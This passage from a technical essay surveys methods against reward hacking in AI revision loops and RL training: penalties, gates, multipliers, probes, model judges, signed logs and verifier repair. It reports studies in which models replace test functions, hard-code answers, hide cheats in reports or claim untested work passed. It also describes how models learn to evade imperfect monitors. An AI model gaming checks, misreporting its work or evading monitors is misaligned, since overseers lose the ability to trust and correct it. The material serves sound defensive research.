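Suppose an honest revision of a program gains 2 points, a revision that stores the test answers gains 6, and storing answers counts as a violation of size 1. The reviser later finds another violation that gains 8. The loop keeps whichever revision has the highest penalised score.

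| λ | Honest revision (gains 2) | Violation (gains 6) | Violation (gains 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

At λ = 3, the first violation, worth 6, scores 3 after the penalty and beats the compliant option, which scores 2. Raising λ to 5 lowers that violation's score to 1, but a later violation worth 8 still scores 3. Until that second violation appears, the designers may think they have solved the problem.

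A fixed penalty works only if it exceeds the largest advantage a violation can have over the best honest revision. That advantage is 6 here, but it would be 8 if the reviser had found no honest improvement. Designers can sometimes cap the reward and set the penalty above the cap. The speed score has no natural cap, so they would have to impose one.

With an adaptive multiplier, the designers don't need to know the advantage beforehand. With η = 2 and d = 0, the violation worth 8 raises λ from 5 to 5 + 2 × (1 − 0) = 7. The same violation would now score 8 − 7 = 1 and lose to the alternative's 2. But the loop has already kept it once, and later revisions may build on it. A violation worth 10 would still win at λ = 7, because it would score 10 − 7 = 3.

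With d = 0, the multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below zero. It can fall if d allows a small amount of violation. Suppose d = 0.1 and the reviser offers both the honest revision and the violation worth 8 in every round. Each clean round lowers λ by 0.2, and each violation raises it by 1.8. The loop settles into a cycle in which λ falls to 5.8, the loop picks the violation once, λ rises to 7.6, and nine clean rounds follow. One round in ten is a violation, exactly the rate the limit allows. That rate may be acceptable for a minor fault, but not for opening a protected file.

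A gate with a perfect detector rejects both violations at once, whatever they gain, and needs no multiplier, but it gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose the company's existing program gives wrong answers on 40 of 1,000 checks, and a revision reduces this to 10. A gate that requires zero errors rejects the revision and leaves the worse program in place.

A strict priority order, which compares violation costs first and rewards only when the costs are equal, would accept it. This order makes the same choices as the gate in the table, where honest revisions have cost 0 and violations have cost 1. But it ranks a program with 9 errors above one with 10, even if the first runs a hundred times slower. If the measured cost is noisy, two revisions will rarely tie, so reward may almost never affect the choice. No fixed λ reproduces this order in general. At λ = 7, a difference of 0.1 in cost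 changes the score by 0.7 points, so a larger gain in reward outweighs it. A practical compromise is to reject any revision that has more errors than the current program and choose among the rest by reward.

### Can one reward do the same job?

If some fixed reward always gave the same result as a limit on violations, designers could in principle find that reward and do without a separate signal. Two results in reinforcement learning theory appear to conflict on whether such a reward always exists.

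Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that constrained problems do not reduce to a single reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that moves between situations by choosing actions. The reward hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that maximising one accumulated number can represent any goal.)

The argument relies on problems whose best policy must randomise. In a version of Szepesvári's example, an agent starts on the left with probability 3/4 and on the right otherwise, and only its first move counts. There is a main reward and a second reward, and the average of the second must not fall below zero. On the right, the agent earns 1 under both. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. Always moving breaks the constraint,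 while an agent that never moves earns an average main reward of 0.25. Moving with probability 1/3 just meets the constraint and raises that average to 0.5.

With a single fixed reward, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, so no weighting of the two rewards can make the one-in-three policy the only best one. At most, a weighting can make it tie with other policies, some of which break the constraint.

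*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a result that sounds like the opposite. For each λ, the highest value of $L$ that any policy achieves is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that best reward, and the paper shows that it is zero. The proof uses the fact that an agent can mix two policies to obtain any weighted average of their rewards and costs.

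Both results hold in the example when the violation is worth 8 and the limit is one violation in ten. The best mixture within the limit earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 on average.

| λ | What maximises the penalised score | Upper bound on reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | always the violation | 3.5 |
| 6 | any mixture of the two | 2.6 |
| 7 | always the honest revision | 2.7 |

At λ = 6 the bound equals the true best reward, so the duality gap is zero. But a policy that violates the constraint one time in ten gets the same penalised score at λ = 6 as one that violates it every time, so a reviser that maximises this score may not find the best policy.

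*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reconciles the two results with an example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem. With fixed weights, however, the agent stays in one region permanently or avoids both as much as it can, or all policies score equally well.

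Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts, and let its behaviour depend on them. When the agent has neglected a region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent goes there. The multiplier therefore records how far the agent has fallen short, which a fixed reward doesn't do. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets the constraints over time, with a reward close to the best possible.

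The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that if the updates stop at an arbitrary step, the current policy may not be close to the best one. This is a serious limitation for a revision loop, which usually ends by delivering one program or model. In the ten-round cycle, stopping at a random round would carry a one-in-ten chance of delivering the violation.

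Szepesvári also accepts multipliers, but recommends adjusting them faster than the policy. Most published methods adjust them more slowly, which made the policy swing between extremes in a small simulation. Paternain and colleagues prove that the bound on reward converges for one such method, but the policy can still swing.

The zero-gap theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). No policy can meet the second requirement if the limit is zero and costs are never negative, so the theorem does not cover an outright ban. The result holds only approximately for policies represented by a neural network, and Paternain and colleagues concede that many networks in use are too restricted even for the approximate result. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong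 Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap reappears when the agent is uncertain how its environment works.

Szepesvári's objection has less force for an outright ban. The best policy never violates the ban, and in a simple choice like the one in the table, a fixed penalty above the largest possible gain is enough to select that policy. Designers who can detect every violation and bound the reward could include the ban in a single score. They would still benefit from recording violations separately, because they rarely know the largest gain and a single total doesn't show why a score is low. Separate records matter more for a constraint with an allowance, because the loop has to track how much of the allowance it has used.

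Paternain and colleagues also argue that stating the limit directly is more practical, because designers usually know what violation rate they can accept, but there is no simple relation between a penalty and the rate it produces. In one of their simulations, an agent can reach its goal over an unsafe bridge or by a longer route over a safe one. They specified that the agent should avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and the algorithm found the multiplier.

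### A separate cost for harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used an adaptive multiplier to train a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains a model against one reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a rater who must choose one answer has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

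Dai and colleagues asked raters to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the judgments made the training data more consistent. Raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

One model learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learned a cost from the safety judgments, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that no answer could have a positive cost. This is hard to guarantee for every answer with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

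That change weakens the constraint more than it may seem, because harmless answers have negative costs. Nine answers at −1 and one seriously harmful answer at +5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. A plain count of violations wouldn't let safe answers offset a harmful one.

Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the team's test prompts. After three rounds of training, that fell to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the team also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

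The comparison with fixed penalties is a better test of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but fell short of the adaptive version. The search was coarse, and GPT-4 judged the comparisons. The zero-gap result suggests that a well-chosen fixed weight could nearly match the adaptive version's trade-off, so the experiment is probably better evidence that a good weight is hard to find than that none exists.

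Later work has mostly changed the kind of limit or the way of enforcing it:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the average with a constraint that must hold with high confidence.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.
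- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

### Removing the incentive or adding a penalty

Safe RLHF deals with harms that people can label. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) study a model that has already learned to exploit its reward, and compare a repaired reward with two kinds of penalty. They first infer what training rewarded by comparing the model's answers with those of an earlier version. They then split this reconstructed reward into features, such as padding or stock refusal phrases, and mark those that are unusually strong in known examples of hacking.

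Their simplest remedy retrains the model on the remaining features, so that hacking earns no reward. A second subtracts a fixed multiple of the hacking features. A third caps the average contribution of those features and enforces the cap with an adaptive multiplier. The table compares these remedies on three problems: a gap between the visible reward and a trusted "gold" reward, a preference for long answers, and refusal of harmless requests.

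| Training | Gap between visible and gold reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Hacking features removed | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive multiplier | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

Removing the incentive reduced the reward gap about 85% as much as the fixed penalty did. In this setting, most of the improvement came from a better score, and a penalty added a smaller amount. The fixed and adaptive penalties performed similarly on all three measures, as one would expect if the fixed penalty was well chosen. The main advantage of the adaptive version is that the penalty doesn't need tuning, although someone still has to choose the ceiling.

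Beigi and colleagues describe the ceiling as guaranteed once training converges, but it applies only to an average, and only to the hacking features their method identified. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it can't address a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

When a monitor flags an attempt during training, the designers can lower its reward or leave it out of the update. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, compares the two. In the benchmark, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on programming problems checked by a function called run_tests(). The model could replace this function with its own version. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run without countermeasures, it discovered the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 steps,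 and then hacked about 79% of the time on test problems.

A correct answer earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for the right format. A flagged answer lost 3 points as a penalty, so a hack that the monitor caught earned only 0.5. The alternative, screening, discarded flagged answers so that they had no direct effect on the weights. Each combination of monitor and response to flagged answers had three training runs.

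With a perfect monitor, which could see the real test results, penalties kept hacking at about 0%, while screening let it reach 0.9%. Both resulting models were better at programming than a model trained without the loophole. The researchers found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

They also simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time by flipping some of the correct labels. Penalties again prevented more hacking than screening did, but did more harm to the model's programming performance. With the 90% monitor and a penalty, one run in three learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

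A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did better despite being right only about 80% of the time during training. With the probe as monitor, no run that used penalties learned to hack, while one run that used screening did. The last monitor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection, while two of three runs that used screening learned to hack. Programming performance suffered with both methods.

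Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. If there were 15 runs of each kind, chance could easily produce that difference, so these counts alone don't show that penalties are better.

The failure with the 90% monitor has a simple explanation. A hack earned 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, for an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

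An honest answer that failed the tests normally earned 0.5, so hacking earned more than failing honestly. The benchmark's researchers suggest a penalty of 4 points, which would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1. But an honest, correct answer that the monitor wrongly flagged would then earn −0.5.

Whether hacking earns more than honest work also depends on how often honest work succeeds. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest answer in ten, and the model solves a problem with probability $s$, an honest attempt earns $0.2 + 3s$ on average under the original penalty. That is less than the 0.8 for hacking when $s$ is below 20%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) puts the average for an honest attempt at about 1.25, with a solution rate of about 35%. So a penalty can make honest work earn more on average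 while hacking still earns more on the hardest problems. Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems to training reduced hacking.

The 2025 benchmark's results also suggest why hacking rose slowly under screening even with a perfect monitor. Some answers solved the problem and also replaced the test function. Screening didn't count these as hacks, so training continued to reward them, and the model replaced the function more often. When it did so on problems it couldn't solve, the answers were hacks. Screening discarded those answers, but nothing taught the model to avoid them.

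A gate therefore keeps rejected revisions out of a program that the loop revises. But when the loop revises a model's weights, discarding a bad attempt doesn't prevent the model from making another one, either later in training or after release. A penalty at least provides a training signal against such attempts.

Wong and colleagues followed up the 2025 benchmark with ten runs for each condition. When the penalties came from an ordinary probe or a language-model judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs. A probe trained similarly to the one in the 2025 benchmark, which had learned from examples of hacking in the same programming task, suppressed hacking much better than one trained on other data.

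How a penalty enters training may also matter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that lowering the reward for flagged answers kept hacking low in all three runs, while adding one monitor's penalty directly to the training loss failed in one of three runs.

Designers also cannot just make the penalty as large as possible, because a larger penalty widens the difference in reward between an attempt the monitor catches and one it misses. Wong and colleagues found that strong penalties suppressed more hacking but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor.

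## Detecting violations and repairing the score

A penalty or a gate can act only on the violations its detector finds, and every kind of detector misses some violations and flags some legitimate work. These errors determine how many revisions a loop can compare before a violation probably gets through. Designers can also respond to a discovered violation by changing the visible reward so that the violation no longer increases it.

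### Rules, held-out tests and model judges

The easiest detector to build and run is a fixed rule, such as one that flags any change to the test files. It is consistent but catches only the violations its author thought of. Held-out tests take more work to write and protect. They can expose a shortcut nobody foresaw, but only if the shortcut makes the program give a wrong answer. A model judge can recognise what code is for, but each review costs money and its mistakes are harder to predict.

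Gabor and colleagues compared all three on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, most of its test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit any of these files. The team held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They flagged programs that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, flagged any edit to the test files, and had model judges classify the finished programs. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

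The held-out tests flagged 14 programs from three coding agents. Seven were reward hacks. Three used what Gabor and colleagues call heuristics, such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. The remaining four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another three heuristic programs passed all the held-out tests because the problem's test cases covered too few situations. Some agents stored so few answers that they failed the visible tests, so this check did not flag them either.

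The file-edit check was less useful because it could detect that a file had changed but not whether the change helped the agent cheat. Google's agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the test script in six runs and edited it in one, but its program was correct every time, and the deletions seem to have been cleanup.

Most of the judges did well. GPT-5 judged 308 submissions from the other two agents, 12 of which were reward hacks. On problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no hacks. On the few problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, though most of these four errors were on debatable cases.

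This record is less impressive than it looks. People reviewed the flagged submissions but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that fooled every detector would probably have counted as honest work. The problems were also short and self-contained. Gabor and colleagues point out that METR, on more complex tasks, had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, compared with 1% for GPT-5 here, while both missed one hack in six.

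Judges can also repeatedly err in the same direction. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, a 2026 test of model detectors, reports that when the user in a transcript missed a hack and accepted the work, the judges often cited that acceptance as a reason to call the work harmless. In BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues found that two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on only 86.4% of those where they had to decide whether a good score could be luck.

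### What people add

People find some questions harder to label than others, though researchers usually treat human labels as the correct answer. For *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator labelled 305 runs without seeing the model judge's labels. The annotator agreed with the final labels on whether the agent took a shortcut in 97.0% of runs, which is all a gate needs to know, but agreed on the kind of shortcut only 78.5% of the time. The annotator also used a language model to help read the code, so the check was not purely human.

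In BAITBENCH, both model judges matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. Prasad and colleagues describe this as an audit of disagreements, so the result probably understates the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

The main problem with human review is that people read too slowly to check every program when a loop proposes thousands. They are more useful for checking a sample, settling disputed alarms and labelling the examples that designers use to measure other detectors.

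### A record the agent cannot edit

A detector may also fail because someone has altered or omitted the evidence. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran coding agents in a sealed container while a program outside it signed a log of every command, so any later change to the log would invalidate the signature. The host computer also counted network attempts, copied the agent's files after the container stopped and reran the tests on the copy. In the main experiment, no correct program could pass the visible tests, so any agent that passed them had cheated.

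Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, always by writing a special case for the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed fewer than 3% of theirs. Ghosh then compared detectors on 55 cheats and 202 honest passes.

| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Model judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
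| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The rules checked for test values copied into the program, among other things, so they missed simple special cases such as returning 0 when the input is 0. The judge did equally well with the final report alone because the agent admitted the special case in all 55 reports. Ghosh had asked for those reports, however, and Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheats when they were not asked. Asking is an easy way to detect cheating, but it relies on the agent's honesty, which a loop that penalised confessions might train away.

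The record didn't catch any cheats that the judge missed, although Ghosh had expected it to. But it did preserve events that left no trace in the final files. In three runs, Sonnet changed a failing test, ran it and then restored the original. In a later pilot of 40 runs, Sonnet wrote five reports saying that the tests passed when it hadn't yet run them, although it corrected all five.

In a separate demonstration, a scripted agent edited its own transcript to hide two commands. A simple keyword check, standing in for a judge, did not flag the edited transcript, but the signed log still contained both commands. The signed log therefore protects against this kind of tampering, though Sonnet never attempted it when it had the same opportunity in Ghosh's 40-run pilot.

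A record of the run matters more when the finished work looks perfect. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. It found the hidden answers online, converted them to the required format, and earned the same reward as an agent that did the work honestly. With evidence from the system that ran the tasks, the paper's detector was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that used a loophole from runs that could have but didn't. A detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate. Even with a complete record, someone has to judge whether a downloaded file was a legitimate source or an answer key.

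Changing a model's instructions can prevent some cheating without a detector. When Ghosh added "This session is recorded" to Sonnet's instructions, cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 6. An instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced them to 1. Honest passes barely changed. Ghosh measured these effects only on Sonnet and warns that they may not last through training that rewards cheating.

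### Reading a model's internal activity

Probes and other monitors that read a model's internal activity need both access to that activity and labelled examples of the violation. Researchers often collect those examples from a model that already cheats, and by then retraining may have reinforced the cheating.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* describes a monitor built beforehand. The researchers started with gpt-oss-20b in a coding environment with three known loopholes, which the model exploited in only 5 of 1,995 responses. They had another model write about a thousand sample responses, some using a loophole, some considering one and rejecting it, and some solving the problem without considering one. They recorded gpt-oss-20b's internal activity as it processed these texts, and trained a small network to recognise passages that adopted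 an exploit.

They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a later version of gpt-oss-20b that had learned through reinforcement learning to hack in about half its responses. The monitor flagged all 278 hacked responses in the test set and raised 14 false alarms among the other 275. Ten of those 14 responses contained reasoning about an exploit. In one, the model settled on an exploit but stopped before writing any code.

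This is a strong result for violations that designers can describe in advance, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the correct labels came from fixed rules that searched the final answers for the same three exploits. The monitor matched those rules, but the test couldn't show whether it would catch a hack that the rules missed. The researchers also looked at the later model's outputs before setting the alarm threshold, so they did not prepare everything in advance. When they used the monitor to steer the model away from hacking, the three exploits disappeared but some hard-coded answers remained.

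Designers also cannot assume that a monitor will keep working as the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that compressing a model's weights leaves most monitors intact, while fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. The signal is usually still there, but the old monitor no longer reads it correctly. Nobody will notice the failure without retesting the monitor, but fixing it sometimes takes little effort.

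In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, the monitor still flagged nearly all the known hacks after the researchers used it to lower rewards during training. After they trained the model directly to reduce the monitor's score, it flagged none of those hacks at the original threshold.

### How much an imperfect gate lets through

These error rates can extend the earlier calculation in which 1% of candidates break the constraint and every violation outscores every honest candidate. If a gate catches 90% of violations, 0.1% of all candidates are violations that get through. The chance of at least one among $n$ independent candidates is

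$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

| Candidates | No gate | Gate catches 90% | Gate catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A detector that misses a tenth as many violations lets the loop compare about ten times as many candidates at the same risk. But showing that a detector is good enough for a long search is hard. One that catches all 55 violations in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. If 1% of candidates contain violations, that miss rate would give a 39% chance of at least one undetected violation in 1,000 candidates.

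Random false alarms add little work for such a loop. If the gate wrongly rejects honest candidates at METR's rate of 4.6%, the loop needs about 5% more honest candidates to make up for it. False alarms add much more work if a person has to review every alarm. Among 1,000 candidates, the 90% gate would flag nine real violations and about 46 honest candidates, so five alarms in six would be false.

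False alarms also do more damage when they reject the best work. In the speed task, a rule against suspiciously large speed-ups would catch the program with stored answers, but it would also reject the formula N(N + 1)/2, leaving the company with its slow loop.

Some loops stop at the first candidate that passes the gate instead of comparing many. More attempts then make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make the accepted candidate more trustworthy. Suppose 0.1% of candidates are violations that the gate misses, and the gate accepts all correct, honest work. If half of all candidates are correct and honest, about 0.2% of accepted candidates are violations. If only 0.1% of all candidates are correct and honest, half of the accepted candidates are violations.

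Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern with real programming tests. Programs that passed the tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models. Once the researchers penalized accepting a faulty program, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. For weak models, the best limit was sometimes zero.

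All these figures assume that the reviser doesn't learn what the gate misses. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of violation, and the gate always catches nine of them but never the tenth. Its catch rate starts at 90%. If the reviser learns to commit only the tenth kind, the 1% of candidates with violations all get through, and the risk over 100 candidates returns to 63%, as if there were no gate. The gate would still catch 90% of the old examples, so retesting it on those wouldn't show that its catch rate had dropped.

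If the gate's errors were random, there would be no such blind spot to learn. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or outperformed real ones of equal or higher accuracy. They conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training says little about how well it will work during training, because models learn to exploit patterns in its mistakes. (Random errors have their own weakness. If the gate judges each submission afresh, a violation submitted ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once.)

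### Using violations to mend the score

If designers change the visible reward so that a violation no longer increases it, they may not need a separate signal for violations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, describes a system called DR Tulu that adds a rule to the rubric whenever it detects a new hack during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

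As with the toxic tweets, a more accurate judge doesn't make up for a missing criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after it was trained with a strong judge on medical questions. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Similar judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

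In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such gaps in verifiers, the programs that score agents' work. They audited 1,968 tasks and found 323 that agents could pass without solving. Their repair loop uses three agents. A hacker tries to pass a task without solving it, a fixer changes the verifier to reject the successful exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

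The repaired verifiers were tested with attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the Gemini 3 Flash agents that had made the repairs. Some attacks followed exploits that others had already reported. For the rest, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to find its own exploits.

| Result | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: reported exploits that worked | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini's own attacks that worked | 76% | 0% |
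| KernelBench: honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: reported exploits that worked | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: Gemini's own attacks that worked | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

To save time on KernelBench, the team had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which never used the standard way of loading custom code. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, so the final verifier rejected every honest solution. The team then showed the fixer its mistakes and had it relax two defences. When they applied the same relaxation to the verifier from the fifth round, the success rate of Gemini's own attacks rose from 0% to 61%. Improving either the rejection of hacks or the acceptance of honest work can worsen the other, so designers have to measure both after every repair.

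All the KernelBench tasks in the study share one verifier, so a repair found on one task protected the rest. Terminal Bench has varied command-line tasks, and much of the checking is task-specific. Some repairs on Terminal Bench were too strict. In a task to fix a statistical model, a new check stopped agents from faking success but also rejected legitimate changes to the model's formula.

One Terminal Bench task can't be repaired this way. It asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Ordinary deletion leaves the container in the same visible state, so checking that state can't show whether the agent overwrote the file first. A protected log of the agent's commands could help because it records how the agent reached the result.

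Repairing the score also doesn't correct the scores of versions that the loop has already accepted. If the loop saved its best program under the old score, the designers need to rescore that program and any others the loop may build on. Otherwise, new versions may still have to outscore a hack.

### Letting the model rewrite its rubric

*Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) has the model that exploited a rubric repair it. The model writes an answer under a faulty rubric, explains how the answer meets the rubric, rewrites the rubric, and then answers again under the new one. Exploiting the flaw and then justifying the result is meant to help the model recognise the flaw.

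Gallego tested five models on creative writing. Each rubric contained a planted line of code that assigned the maximum score to any text containing an irrelevant word, such as "exorbitant". On average, 59% of first answers used the word, compared with 3.2% of answers revised after the models had rewritten their rubrics. Telling the models not to exploit the rubric reduced the figure from 59% to only about 42%. Another model, judging by the original rubric without the planted line, rated the revised answers at least as highly as the first ones.

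The experiment may overstate how well models recognise a flawed score. In the published example, the planted code is labelled "INTERNAL, do NOT release this", and the model is then prompted for a version of the rubric "for further usage with other LLMs". A model could remove the code by following the label, without recognising that the code rewarded the wrong thing. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler than planted ones. If a rubric omits a condition, as the speed score omits correctness at N = 7, there is no suspicious line to delete, and the model would have to work out what is missing.

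## Telling the reviser what it broke

Gallego's models had to find the flaw in their rubric themselves. When a detector has already found a violation, the designers can describe it in the next prompt and request a repair. In the speed task, the message might read: "Your program returns 0 at N = 7, where the correct answer is 28. Fix this and keep the speed-up." Violation feedback of this kind works with any reviser that takes text as input, and nobody has to choose the size of a penalty.

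Feedback on a violation depends on what the reviser did, unlike a general instruction such as "do not cheat". It also differs from a constraint written before work starts, such as "the program must return the correct sum for every N", which gives the reviser a goal but doesn't show whether the reviser met it.

Only the message about N = 7 needs a detector, so only it can be a false alarm. A false alarm may lead the reviser to break a correct program, as the corrupted tests did in the COBALT experiment. Even an accurate message reveals a test, which lets the reviser store a fourth answer, so designers sometimes withhold the reason for a rejection. Unlike a gate, a message also doesn't stop the reviser from submitting the same program again.

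### Naming the broken constraint each round

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built feedback on broken constraints into a revision loop of up to 20 rounds. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on 189 tasks, split evenly among programming problems, maths problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. After each round, the system checked the answer against a list of constraints. Code, for example, had to be valid Python, avoid certain imports and contain no hard-coded answers. The next prompt listed any violations and asked the model to fix them.

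The loop also had safeguards that didn't depend on the model's compliance. It stopped if an answer met none of its constraints, if quality seemed likely to decline, or if the text differed too much from the first answer in meaning, wording or layout. The last check can't distinguish harmful changes from improvements, because correcting a wrong solution also changes the text.

| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Violations |
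|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 170 |

The zeros for programming and maths are not evidence that the messages work. If the model never broke a constraint in either, the prompts had no violations to list, and the gains in quality came from the rest of the loop.

The messages could have made a difference only on the truthfulness tasks. Violations there peaked in the middle rounds, although effective messages should have reduced them from the start. Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. Both are hard to fix on request. A model can remove a forbidden import by deleting a line, but to stop fabricating it has to know which of its claims are false.

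Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the loop without its safeguards. They call the comparison with an unguarded loop "implicit" and expect that it would have drifted further and broken more constraints. We therefore can't tell whether the 170 violations are fewer than the model would have produced without the safeguards.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Sahoo and colleagues give the share of tasks that converged, meaning that quality stopped changing, as 27.5%, 91.5% and 91.0% in different places. The count printed beside the 27.5% figure, 173 of 189, is 91.5%. They also report 3,780 rounds in total, exactly 20 per task, although the loop should have stopped once a task converged, which took eight or nine rounds on average. *SAHOO* is more useful as a design for this kind of loop than as evidence that the design works.

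### Repairs that break something else

A better test would vary how much feedback the reviser gets about its mistake. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) did this with feedback on wrong answers instead of broken constraints. Qwen3-4B answered 180 questions using a short set of instructions, called a playbook. The same model then rewrote the playbook after receiving either one question it had got wrong with the correct answer, the name of a category in which it was weak, or no feedback.

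Showing the reviser a specific failure directed the repair toward that failure. The rewritten playbooks fixed the question shown 52% of the time (14 of 27 cases), compared with 27% for the other questions the model had got wrong. But the overall score fell by an average of 19.0 points. With the original playbook, the model got 143 questions right and 37 wrong. The average rewrite fixed about 10 of the 37 and broke about 44 of the 143.

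Vaguer feedback was worse. Rewrites lost 38.4 points when the feedback was a category name and 35.4 when there was no feedback, though there were only nine such rewrites in all. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from rewriting the playbook, and specific feedback limited that damage.

Changes to one line of the playbook explain much of the loss. That line told the model to reason briefly and to finish with a line beginning "Answer:". Rewrites that kept it lost 4.9 points on average, and rewrites that changed it lost 26.0. When the scoring allowed longer answers and other formats, about half of the overall loss disappeared.

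If an edit repairs a share $r$ of $F$ failures and breaks a share $b$ of the other $N - F$ answers, the score changes by

$$\frac{rF - b(N - F)}{N}.$$

The rewrites repaired 28% of the failures but broke 31% of the correct answers. They would have raised the score only if they had broken fewer than about 7% of the correct answers.

The same calculation gives a stricter limit for constraints, because a revision usually meets most of them already. Suppose a program breaks one constraint out of 20, and the reviser always repairs the reported violation. If the repair has more than a one-in-19 chance of breaking each of the other constraints, the revised program will break more constraints on average than the original.

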